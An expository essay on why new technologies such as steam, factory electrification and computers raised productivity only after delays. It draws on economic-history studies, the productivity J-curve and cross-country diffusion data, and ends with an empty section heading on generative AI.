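On the redesign view, a new ability raises output only after firms rebuild their work around it. The best-known evidence comes from American factories. Power companies began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made this delay famous in 1990 with *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a short paper comparing computers with dynamos, or electric generators. If firms needed forty years to make good use of electric motors, they might need as long to make good use of abler workers, though that depends on what caused the delay with motors.

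### From one steam engine to a motor for every machine

A steam-powered factory usually had a single engine, which turned long metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling of each floor (Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983). Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. The whole system ran from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and friction in the shafts used a third to three quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room could stop, and an engine failure could shut down the whole factory.

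At first, manufacturers simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. In 1895 a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, had two motors in its basement that drove 1,700 looms through the same kind of shafts and belts the steam engines had turned. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but nothing on the factory floor had changed.

In the 1890s some firms adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could switch off a department that had no work, and a breakdown stopped only one group. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up at most 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of those costs.

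The larger gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Firms could place machines in the order the work passed through them, and could stop or move one without disturbing the others. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been. Walls and roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so firms could build light, single-storey buildings and move materials through them in a line. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

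These reports came from enthusiasts, but they show that engineers knew the main advantage of electricity about twenty years before most factories benefited from it.

### The surge of the 1920s

New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to a History News Network column that retells David's argument. Devine dates the first factory motor to about 1883. The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing.

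| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour, change over the previous ten years | Output per unit of capital, change over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

Between 1919 and 1929, factories increased their output by 64 per cent while using 5 per cent fewer hours of work and only 8 per cent more capital. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year in that decade, after about thirty years of growth below 1 per cent. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so most of them must have shared a cause.

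Electricity's share rose about as much in the 1910s as in the 1920s, yet only the second rise came with a surge in productivity. The standard explanation is that factories mostly used group drive in the first period and moved to unit drive in the second. Nobody counted how many factories used each system, so Devine inferred the timing from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools. The statistics also offer some indirect support. Unit drive needs five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor must handle its own machine's heaviest load. Power capacity per unit of capital hardly changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by 36 per cent in ten years.

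### What held factories back

David and Wright attribute the slow start largely to old factories that still worked. A firm with a working steam-powered mill would have had to write off its engine and shafts, and often the building, to get the full benefit of unit drive. Many firms instead added motors to their existing equipment, which helps explain why output per unit of capital kept falling until 1919.

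Old factories can't explain the whole delay, because manufacturing was expanding fast. By Devine's figures, the capital stock more than tripled between 1899 and 1919, so at least two thirds of the capital in use in 1919 was less than twenty years old. Firms had many opportunities to build for unit drive, and something must have discouraged them from doing so more often.

The price of electricity probably contributed to the delay. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves, and many small firms could not afford a power plant. Utilities then built larger stations with steam turbines and joined towns into regional networks, helped by a shift from municipal to state regulation. Their prices fell substantially in real terms after 1914, and by 1919 most motor capacity ran on purchased power. Suitable machines were also scarce. In 1901, toolmakers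 generally still designed their products to be driven by belts, and a 1928 textbook described building the motor into the tool as only a trend.

Firms also lacked people who knew how to redesign a factory, and installing motors did not raise output unless somebody worked out how to use them. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering work for free, which suggests that many customers could not have done it themselves. David and Wright add that managers had to change how they defined tasks and products. This shortage of expertise is the cause most relevant to a rise in intelligence, but neither Devine nor David and Wright estimate how many years it added to the delay.

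The labour market changed for reasons unrelated to electrification. More than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws in the early 1920s ended mass immigration. Relative to prices, industrial workers' hourly pay was 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective, and workers changed jobs less often. Electrified factories needed reliable staff anyway, because a disruption at one point could hold up the whole line. David and Wright think the 1920s were exceptional because the labour market changed while factories were electrifying. If so, the length of the American delay depended partly on when the war and the immigration laws came.

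### Britain and Japan

To find out how much of this was unique to America, David and Wright compared it with two other countries. The table shows yearly TFP growth in manufacturing.

| Country | Before the surge | During the surge | After the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–19) | 5.3% (1919–29) | just under 2% (1929–37) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) | 2.2% (1930–38) |
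| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–37) | not reported |

Productivity growth rose in all three countries as their factories electrified. Output per unit of capital rose in every branch of British manufacturing between 1924 and 1937, as it had in most American industries, even though Britain had lost export markets and its currency was overvalued. This supports the view that electricity itself had a large effect.

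The surge seems to have been sharper in America than in Japan. Over roughly thirty years, manufacturing TFP grew by about 2.5 per cent a year in America and 2.9 per cent in Japan, but the Japanese growth was steadier. David and Wright suggest that the First World War held back investment in American factories, so part of the American surge may have been growth that the war had postponed. The comparison with Japan is uncertain because an older set of estimates shows Japanese manufacturing productivity growing more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright prefer the newer figures, which adjust for changes in working hours and in how heavily firms used their capital.

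Britain and Japan both electrified faster once they had started. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan's factories were more electrified than American ones by 1930. Many of its small workshops had never owned a steam engine, so they had no old power system to write off. They could buy technology that other countries had already developed, and went directly from hand looms to power looms with small electric motors.

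Higher wages alone did not produce a surge in productivity. Real manufacturing wages rose by about 4.5 per cent a year in both Britain and America between 1913 and 1924, but productivity responded much less in Britain. David and Wright think education may be part of the reason. American high schools were producing many more graduates, and employers valued them more for their ability to read, calculate and adapt to new routines than for technical knowledge. In Britain, apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. If this is right, a more able workforce helped a new technology raise productivity sooner. But the two economies differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

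### Quick gains near cheap power

Newer research challenges the idea that factories needed decades to adapt. Factory-level records are scarce because the manuscripts of the American manufacturing census have not survived (*Gains from factory electrification*, 2025). *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses the published totals for each industry in large urban counties between 1890 and 1940.

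Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near large hydroelectric plants had cheap power long before others did. Cheap power matters most to industries that use a lot of it. If electricity raised productivity, those industries should have pulled ahead of other industries faster in counties near the plants than elsewhere.

Fiszbein and colleagues found that this was already happening by 1900. By 1920, being within 70 kilometres of a plant had raised output per worker by about 10 per cent more in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use than in one at the 25th. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the energy-intensive industries in these counties were also using more capital, employing relatively fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled workers, and dividing the work among a wider range of occupations.

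When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without accounting for location, the familiar long delay reappeared. They argue that electricity was not yet worth its cost for most factories, but that those that could get it cheaply gained almost at once. If they are right, the national delay occurred mostly because factories were waiting for affordable power.

This is good evidence against the claim that reorganisation always takes decades, but it doesn't explain the whole surge of the 1920s. Census totals don't record whether a factory used group or unit drive, and Fiszbein and colleagues accept that much of the early gain may have come directly from cheaper energy. A 10 per cent difference is small compared with the 72 per cent rise in output per hour in the 1920s, although comparing counties leaves out any gain they all shared. Factories may have made modest improvements within a few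 years but taken much longer to redesign completely.

### Steam was a poor engine for a long time

Steam took even longer than electricity to raise productivity. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated steam's contribution to British growth in two parts. The first is the effect of having more engines, calculated by multiplying the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that came from engines. Between 1870 and 1910, steam power per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year and that share was about 2.2 per cent, so having more engines added 0.09 percentage points a year to growth.

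The other part of steam's contribution to productivity growth was the saving from cheaper power. In constant prices, the annual cost of a horsepower fell from £7.90 in 1870 to £4.00 in 1910. With 9.7 million horsepower in use, the saving was worth 1.8 per cent of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points a year. Crafts made similar estimates for steam railways.

| Period | Stationary engines, points of yearly growth | Railways, points of yearly growth | Total |
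|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam had raised output per worker by about 21 per cent by 1910. Half of that gain had come by about 1864, 95 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Crafts puts the lag before steam's major impact at about 80 years, compared with 40 for electricity.

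Kishtainy attributes part of this delay to the need to move workers into factories. Crafts puts more weight on the early engines, which ran at low pressure and burned a great deal of coal. For the same power, a Watt engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed 2. High-pressure engines required stronger boilers and did not pay in textile mills until the 1840s. In 1830 water still supplied as much power as steam.

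Factories also had to reorganise much less for steam engines than for electric motors. Devine points out that manufacturers who switched from water to steam distributed power in the same way as before. Crafts cites the historian Nick von Tunzelmann's finding that inventors originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. Most of the delay before 1850 was therefore spent waiting for a better and cheaper engine.

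Reorganisation may have mattered more later in the century. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, gave smoother power and may have helped factories and industrial towns grow. Crafts could not measure such side effects. They probably came mostly after 1850, so including them would increase the estimate of steam's contribution but would not date it any earlier.

Once the technology was good enough, the gains could come much faster, as they did with railways. The first major line opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, and railways made their largest contribution to growth over the next two decades.

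### Learning to build a cotton mill

French cotton spinning shows the effect of reorganisation more clearly, because the machines were already available. People had spun cotton at home, but the new machines needed water or other outside power, so firms had to build mills and bring workers to them. The main features of the machinery were well known, and several French manufacturers sold it, but few people knew how to lay out a mill or manage its workers.

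Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, compared surveys of individual mills from 1806 and 1840. All these mills had already mechanised, yet their productivity varied widely at first and rose by 82 per cent between the surveys. Most of the increase came about because the least productive mills closed and better ones replaced them.

The design of the mills' buildings may help explain the early problems. Early owners seem to have chosen the number of floors and the ground plan almost at random, while later mills were much more alike. In the early years, newer mills were more productive than older ones, even after allowing for their newer machines. If the main difficulty had been learning to operate the machines, the older mills should have had the advantage.

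Juhász and colleagues compared cotton spinning with metalworking and papermaking. Firms in those two industries had worked in purpose-built plants for centuries and could fit new techniques into them without much disruption. Their productivity rose too, by 68 per cent in metalworking and 33 per cent in papermaking, but strong and weak plants improved together. The pattern in cotton spinning therefore probably came from the need to reorganise.

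This supports an important part of the standard story, that firms can own the right machines and still take many years to learn how to organise work around them. Owners seldom rescued a badly organised mill, so the industry's progress depended on how quickly poor mills closed and better ones opened. But productivity in metalworking rose almost as much without such reorganisation, so the results don't show that reorganisation accounted for most of the growth in cotton. The surveys also cover only 1806 and 1840, so they can't show whether most of the gain took ten years or thirty.

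### From better tools to abler people

David and Wright warn against using the history of electricity to predict whether or when computers would raise productivity. Predictions about a rise in people's own ability need even more caution, because several causes of the earlier delays would not apply. Factories had to wait for electricity to become cheaper and mill owners had to wait for engineers to perfect steam power, but abler workers would face neither wait. Those waits account for most of steam's delay and, if Fiszbein and colleagues are right, much of electricity's.

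Old equipment would still delay the gains from higher intelligence somewhat, because employers chose it for less able workers, but it should be less of an obstacle than it was to electrification. A factory that drove its machines from shafts could not get the main benefits of unit drive, which gives each machine its own motor, until its owner rebuilt it, whereas an abler machinist could immediately make fewer mistakes on the old lathe.

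The need for trial and error is more likely to carry over to a rise in intelligence. Abler mill owners might have learned more from each bad design and copied their neighbours sooner, but they would still have had to build and run a mill to find out how well it worked. Evidence from American counties and French mills suggests that such reorganisation can begin within ten years where the benefits are large, and can continue for a generation where nobody yet knows the best method. These periods are better guides than the forty or eighty years, though both come from the adoption of machines.

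A more intelligent population would also have more of the engineers and managers whose scarcity held back electrification. General Electric's salesmen and Detroit Edison's engineers showed manufacturers how to use electricity because their companies profited from selling motors and power. But no supplier has the same reason to show every employer how to use a more able workforce, so the delay could be longer.

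## Why computers were slow to show in the statistics

Computers are a more recent test of the redesign view than steam or electricity, and the data on them are much better, including records from individual firms. In 1987 Robert Solow, who had developed the textbook growth model, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox.

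The table shows yearly productivity growth in the United States. Figures up to the mid-1990s come from Triplett (1998), *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. For later years, figures for output per hour come from Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, and TFP figures come from Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), *The Productivity J-Curve*.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
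| 1948–1973 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 1973 to the mid-1990s | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1995–2004 | nearly 3% | 1.6% |
| After 2004 | about 1.5% (2010s) | 0.4% (2005–2017) |

Productivity growth stayed weak for about eight years after Solow's remark, then sped up for a decade and slowed again. If computers caused the faster growth, they seem to have raised the level of productivity rather than permanently raising its growth rate.

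Computers can hardly have caused the productivity slowdown of 1973, which also affected most other rich countries. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* (Issues in Science and Technology), they made up almost none of American firms' equipment investment in 1975. Triplett quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who said the slowdown was not a computer problem. Economists have three main explanations for why computers did not raise productivity sooner: firms had too few of them, statisticians missed some of the output, and firms had not yet reorganised their work.

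### Too few computers

Economists estimate what computers add to growth much as Crafts did for steam engines, by multiplying computers' share of costs by the growth rate of the computer stock. If computers account for 1 per cent of costs and the stock grows by 25 per cent a year, they add only 0.25 percentage points to yearly growth. Triplett reports that computers made up about 2 per cent or less of the American capital stock. In the national estimates he reviews, computers added around 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in the 1980s, or 0.3 to 0.4 if they earned much higher returns than other equipment.

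Firms spent heavily on computers but replaced them every few years, so the stock stayed small. By 1996, computers made up more than 27 per cent of equipment investment after adjusting for prices, but that adjustment counts one new computer as equal to many old ones. In current dollars, their share was about 14 per cent in 1997.

Computers' small share explains why they added little to growth in the 1980s, but it doesn't explain most of the later boom. The Chicago Fed (2003) cites a government estimate that, after correcting for the business cycle, output per hour grew 1.73 points a year faster in 1995–2002 than in 1973–95. Information technology accounted for 0.53 points of this, 0.40 because workers had more of it to use and 0.13 because computer makers became more efficient. Other equipment added 0.11. Most of the rest, more than a full point, was TFP growth outside the computer industry.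 Firms learning to use computers better could have caused that growth, but so could anything else that made firms more efficient.

A more intelligent population would not face this part of the delay. Labour earns about two thirds of national income, so an improvement in all workers affects a large share of the economy from the start.

### Output that statisticians missed

Banks and insurers were among the heaviest users of computers, and Triplett notes that economists did not agree on how to define these firms' output. Official statistics also miss many gains in convenience, variety and speed. In a draft of *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) give the example of two banks that install cash machines at the same time. Customers get most of the benefit, and revenue may not rise for either bank.

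In 1997, Brynjolfsson and Hitt asked information systems managers at large American firms why they invested in computers. The managers ranked better products and new customers above lower costs. Four of their top five reasons were benefits that statisticians find hard to measure.

One wholesaler installed a computer system to manage its stock and reorganised how staff handled goods. Its TFP then grew by more than 9 per cent a quarter. The firm held much less stock of each product but offered many more products, so its total stock hardly changed. An analyst who looked only at total stock would have concluded that the system had achieved nothing.

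Unmeasured output probably hid some of the benefit of computers, but it does not explain the timing. If statisticians miss the same percentage of output every year, their growth rates are still correct. Measurement would have had to get much worse around 1973 and better around 1995 to produce the figures in the table. The shift towards services, where output is harder to measure, was too gradual to cause such abrupt changes. Triplett points out that slightly more than half of American workers were already outside farming, mining, manufacturing and construction in 1940.

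### Returns that grew over several years

If firms had to reorganise before computers made them more productive, the benefit should appear some years after the purchase. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested this in *Computing Productivity* (2003), using data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. The value of each firm's computers came from a survey company's yearly estimates. They calculated how much each firm's output had grown beyond what its labour and other capital could explain, then checked whether this extra growth was larger at firms that had added computers faster.

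"Computing Productivity: Firm-Level Evidence" (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) compared changes in firms' computer use and productivity over periods of one to seven years. Over one year, computers contributed about as much to productivity as an ordinary investment of the same cost. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much.

The draft covered about 600 firms and gives the simplest version of the estimates for each period. Computers made up about 1 per cent of these firms' costs, so if they earned a normal return, 10 per cent more computers should raise output by about 0.10 per cent.

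| Length of period | Extra output from 10% more computers | Standard error | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10% | 0.04 | 3,936 |
| 2 years | 0.14% | 0.05 | 3,364 |
| 3 years | 0.01% | 0.07 | 2,775 |
| 4 years | 0.23% | 0.07 | 2,190 |
| 5 years | 0.24% | 0.08 | 1,606 |
| 6 years | 0.24% | 0.10 | 1,020 |
| 7 years | 0.28% | 0.15 | 488 |

The effect more than doubles after about four years, but the pattern is uneven, and the seven-year figure is too imprecise to rule out a normal return. Another method, which accounted for firms hiring or firing workers when they bought computers, gave a steadier rise, from 0.09 to 0.44 per cent.

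Errors in the survey could also produce a rising pattern. If the surveyors misjudged the value of a firm's computers, the mistake would hide much of a one-year change but little of a seven-year change. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried to correct for this by predicting each firm's purchases from other information, such as how many of its personal computers were already on a network. They still see an upward trend in the corrected results, but it is hard to find, since the effect was 0.20 per cent over one year and 0.19 per cent over five. The evidence that computers were productive is therefore stronger than the evidence that firms had to wait for the benefit.

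The return looked high partly because the survey missed some costs. It covered only hardware, but software and support staff can cost up to five times as much over a system's life. With those costs included, the long-run return was still about 1.8 times the normal level. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the remainder mainly to new procedures, training and lines of authority, which firms also pay for but do not record as assets. Research and development showed no similar rise over longer periods, which makes it less likely that innovative firms just did better at everything.

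A firm can also gain by taking customers from its rivals, which adds nothing to national output. Brynjolfsson and Hitt doubt that this was common, because total corporate profits did not fall. Their sample also left out most banks and insurers, so it provides little evidence about the industries where output was hardest to measure.

Even on the cautious reading, a delay of four to seven years is much shorter than the forty years Paul David described for electric motors. *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt's review of case studies and firm data, concludes that computers were raising productivity in firms well before the national figures improved. A government that relied on national statistics would have noticed the benefit years late.

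### Computers, skill and decisions

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, And The Demand For Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) examined three changes in large firms: more computers, reorganised work, and new products and services. They found that each change was worth more to a firm that also made the others. Firms that made these changes also tended to employ more skilled workers, and computers raised demand for skill more in firms that had reorganised.

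In the working-paper version, firms that used computers heavily also tended to give ordinary workers broader jobs, let lower-level staff make more decisions, and have more self-managing teams. Computers took over simple, repetitive decisions and collected far more information for the people who made the difficult ones. For example, when a firm records customers' payments on a computer, its salespeople can check a customer's credit during a sale. This is useful only if the firm also changes its rules to let them act on what they see.

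If this explanation is right, a more able workforce could shorten the delay, because more workers could handle the decisions that reorganised firms give them. The evidence is weaker on cause and effect, because well-managed firms may buy computers, hire skilled people and delegate decisions for separate reasons. The sample was also small. *Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, a later study of 6,542 workplaces, notes that the main estimates of Bresnahan and colleagues cover only 250 firms.

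### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising takes staff time, and national accounts mostly record that time as a cost that produces no output. A new office building counts as output in the year workers build it, but a new set of procedures usually does not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked out how this distorts measured productivity.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. This example leaves out the firm's machines to keep the arithmetic simple. For two years, ten of the workers stop making goods and redesign how everyone works. The redesign is worth what it costs, which is $1 million a year in lost output. The ten then return to their old jobs, and the firm produces an extra $600,000 a year for five years, until the new procedures go out of date.

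| Year | Goods produced | Uncounted redesign work | Measured TFP | True TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | none | 100 | 100 |
| 1 and 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million a year | 90 | 100 |
| 3 to 7 | $10.6 million | none | 106 | 100 |

In the first two years, measured TFP is 10 per cent too low because the statistician counts the ten workers' hours but not the new procedures they produce. From year three, it is 6 per cent too high because the procedures are now an input, like a machine, but the statistician does not count them and attributes the extra goods to higher efficiency. A graph of the error dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

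True TFP never changes in this example, because the firm gets only a normal return on its investment. But output per hour really is 6 per cent higher from year three, because procedures do not count as hours of work. The early dip is also partly real for customers, who have fewer goods to buy while the firm redesigns its work.

A rise in intelligence could produce the same pattern. More capable managers might see more ways to improve their firms and move more people from production to redesign. If ability rose overnight, a statistician measuring output per hour a year later might then find a smaller gain than the country had really made, or even a fall.

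For a whole economy, the error in measured TFP growth depends on how fast uncounted investment and the uncounted stock are growing. With slightly simpler notation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result is

measured growth − true growth = [*Ru* − *I*(*i* − *m*)] / *Q*

*I* is the value of the year's uncounted investment, and *i* is its growth rate. *R* is what firms would pay to rent the existing stock of uncounted assets for a year, and *u* is the growth rate of that stock. *m* is measured TFP growth, which is usually small, and *Q* is total output including the uncounted investment.

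Measured growth is too low when *I*(*i* − *m*) is larger than *Ru*. This is likely early on, when firms are rapidly raising spending on redesign but have built up few assets. If uncounted investment is 5 per cent of output and grows by 10 per cent a year, the stock's services are worth 2 per cent of output and grow by 8 per cent, and *m* is 1 per cent, official figures understate yearly growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

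Official figures overstate growth when *Ru* is larger, which happens once firms have a large stock and their investment levels off. For example, investment might be 8 per cent of output and grow by 2 per cent a year, while the stock's services are worth 9 per cent of output and grow by 5 per cent. Official figures would then overstate growth by nearly 0.4 percentage points. The two errors roughly cancel when investment and the stock have long grown at similar, steady rates.

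### How much the statistics missed

Nobody has a direct record of these assets, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated them from share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, some of the difference may be assets missing from its accounts. Among listed American firms between 1962 and 2017, each dollar of recorded assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, and each dollar of accumulated research spending with roughly two. This suggests about a dollar of uncounted assets for each dollar of research spending.

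Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not have similar data for computers and software. They assumed that each dollar of this capital went with $10 of market value, which leaves $9 of uncounted assets. An earlier study had estimated about $12, with a standard error of $4. They also assumed that the stock of uncounted assets grew as fast as ordinary capital. If it did, and if capital's share of income is calculated in the usual way, official figures understate growth when the growth rate of uncounted investment exceeds that of the capital stock by more than measured TFP growth.

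On these assumptions, true TFP was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. Software accounted for most of the difference, because firms' spending on it had grown much faster than their other investment. Hardware added about 3 per cent. Research creates large uncounted assets, but it made almost no difference because firms had increased it steadily for decades.

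The 15.9 per cent depends heavily on the $10 assumption. By a rough calculation, the correction would be 6 or 7 per cent with $5 and less than 1 per cent with $2. Share prices are also an uncertain guide to hidden assets. A firm can be valuable because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and well-run firms may buy more software and also be worth more for other reasons.

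Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the Solow paradox as an example of the J-curve, but in their own estimates, correcting for uncounted investment in computers and software makes a noticeable difference only from the 1990s. Such investment was therefore probably too small to explain the weak productivity figures that Solow saw in 1987.

Official figures understated growth during the boom, so the boom was not simply the later part of the curve, when they overstate it. Adjusted TFP grew by 2.20 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, compared with an official 1.63 per cent, and by 0.71 per cent a year from 2005 to 2017, compared with an official 0.40 per cent. The adjustment therefore makes the slowdown after 2004 larger, at 1.49 percentage points instead of 1.23, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot explain the slowdown. By 2017, firms were still building up software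 assets faster than the statistics could show, so there is much less evidence for the overstatement that should follow.

### Whether the theory can be tested

The main objection to the J-curve is that it can fit almost any productivity figures. It explains weak growth by saying that firms are building hidden assets, and strong growth by saying that they are using them. Syverson writes of AI that measured growth can be too low for well over a decade, and that even persistently slow growth would not show that AI was having no effect. On that view, national productivity figures could not refute the theory within any useful period.

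Other evidence could count against the J-curve explanation. The share-price method can find that a technology comes with few hidden assets, in which case Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the technology would not count as general-purpose. The method can also find large hidden assets but no J-curve, as it did for research. But an investment boom can raise share prices whether or not firms have built anything useful.

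Later output would be a more demanding test. Firms that spend the most on redesign should eventually produce more than similar firms that spent little. Researchers could measure the spending first and predict when the gap should appear. The firm studies suggest four to seven years for computers. If no gap had appeared after ten years, the hidden assets would probably be worth very little.

Researchers could also check whether firms spend enough time and money on redesign to hide the growth. Uncounted investment has to rise by about 1 per cent of national output to hide one percentage point of growth in a single year, and by about as much again to hide another point the next year. Firms could not do this unnoticed for long, because surveys of training, consulting and working time would record the people involved.

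The J-curve cannot fully explain the slowdown that began in 1973, when yearly TFP growth fell from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent. To account for the missing 1.7 points of growth every year until 1995, uncounted investment would have had to reach roughly a third of national output, at a time when computers were only about 2 per cent of the capital stock.

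## How fast technologies spread and whether the delay is shrinking

Electric motors took about forty years to sharply raise factory productivity, while computers seem to have made American firms more productive within four to seven years. If newer technologies generally spread faster, the inventions of a more intelligent population would raise output sooner. Records covering two centuries show that technologies now reach new countries much faster than they used to. The evidence that countries also come to rely on them faster is much weaker.

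### First use, breadth and intensity

A technology's spread involves three delays. The first, the adoption lag, is the number of years between its invention and its first use in a given country. The second is the time it then takes for most people or firms there to start using it, and the third is the additional time before they use it for a large part of what they do.

Countries adopted the internet quickly but took a long time to use it heavily. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimates that the internet reached the average country six years after its invention, which the study dates to 1983. Developing countries, however, used it less than half as intensively as rich countries. Cotton-spinning machinery, invented in 1779, took 117 years to reach the average country, but countries differed much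 less in how intensively they used it.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives the best-known estimate of the adoption lag. It found that, across 15 technologies and 166 countries, countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Differences between countries in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of their differences in income per head.

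Comin and Hobijn did not look for the first telephone or tractor in each country. They inferred the lag from the shape of the curve that shows how use grew. Without the adjustments for national income, the curve is roughly

*u* = *b* + *ct* + *k* ln(*t* − *v* − *D*)

where *u* is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, *t* is the year, *v* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The constants *c* and *k* are the same for every country, but *b* varies with how intensively a country uses the technology. A longer lag moves the curve to the right, and a lower intensity moves it down. Use grows fastest in percentage terms just after the technology arrives, so the bend in the curve shows when that was.

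A gap caused by a late start shrinks over time, but one caused by low intensity doesn't. Suppose *k* is 1 and a country gets a technology ten years after its invention. Twenty years after the invention, it has half as much of the technology as a country that had it from the start, and after a hundred years it has 90 per cent as much.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) applied this method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. Adoption lags fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones, so poor countries partly caught up. But the gap in how intensively countries used technologies was wider for recent inventions than for those made 200 years ago. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones.

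Western countries were 1.9 times as rich as other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times as rich in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technology spread account for about three quarters of that increase. Late arrival of technologies mattered most in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use mattered most in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged. Their measure of intensity also combines the number of producers who use a technology with how much each one uses, so it cannot show which of the two held poor countries back.

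Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies, adding mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric cars. The average lag was 41 years. The table shows some of their estimates.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use, compared with rich countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 years | 86% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
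| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

The percentages probably make the gaps look too small, because the averages seem to include the rich countries. Fink and colleagues give a figure of 53 per cent overall, but 44 per cent for developing countries alone.

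Technologies invented about sixty years later have had adoption lags half as long. Part of the recent fall may come from how researchers choose the starting date. Fink and colleagues count 3G and 4G from their commercial launch, but solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954 and electric cars from a 1973 prototype. Solar power has an average lag of 56 years and electric cars 37, so not every recent technology spread quickly. The newest lags are also short partly because nobody can observe a long one yet. A country that first uses 4G in 2040 will have a lag of 31 years, but that lag is not in today's data.

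Fink and colleagues also conclude that intensity has begun to converge for technologies invented after 1990. That conclusion depends entirely on 2G, 3G and 4G, for which they counted everyone living within range of a network, including people without a phone. The gaps are still large for mobile phones, computers and the internet, where the data come closer to actual use.

### Which technologies spread quickly

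Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, collected a much larger dataset of 5,990 national records covering 130 technologies, and used the 1,750 records that gave reliable growth curves. They measured how long a technology took to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual maximum in a country. The median was 27.5 years. It fell from 44 years for the oldest technology, which came to market in 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, which appeared in 2011.

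Small, cheap, simple and standardised technologies spread faster than large, complex or custom-made ones. Technologies also spread faster if they used little material, wore out sooner or did not have to replace something older. But no combination of these features and countries' characteristics explained more than 32 per cent of the variation in how fast technologies spread.

The study's measure of speed doesn't show how far a technology finally spreads. A technology that stops at a fifth of all firms can have the same 7-year figure as one that reaches them all. The fall in spread times may also be smaller than it appears, because recent technologies that spread slowly are less likely to have a curve complete enough to measure.

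These findings suggest that most AI chatbots should spread quickly, because they are cheap and standardised, and people can use them on computers they already own. Redesigning an insurer's claims department around AI should take longer, because it is a complex, custom-made project. Among technologies that mainly firms adopt, Greene and colleagues found no link between small size and faster spread. A tool that spreads quickly among individuals may therefore still take a long time to change how firms work.

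### How far generative AI has spread

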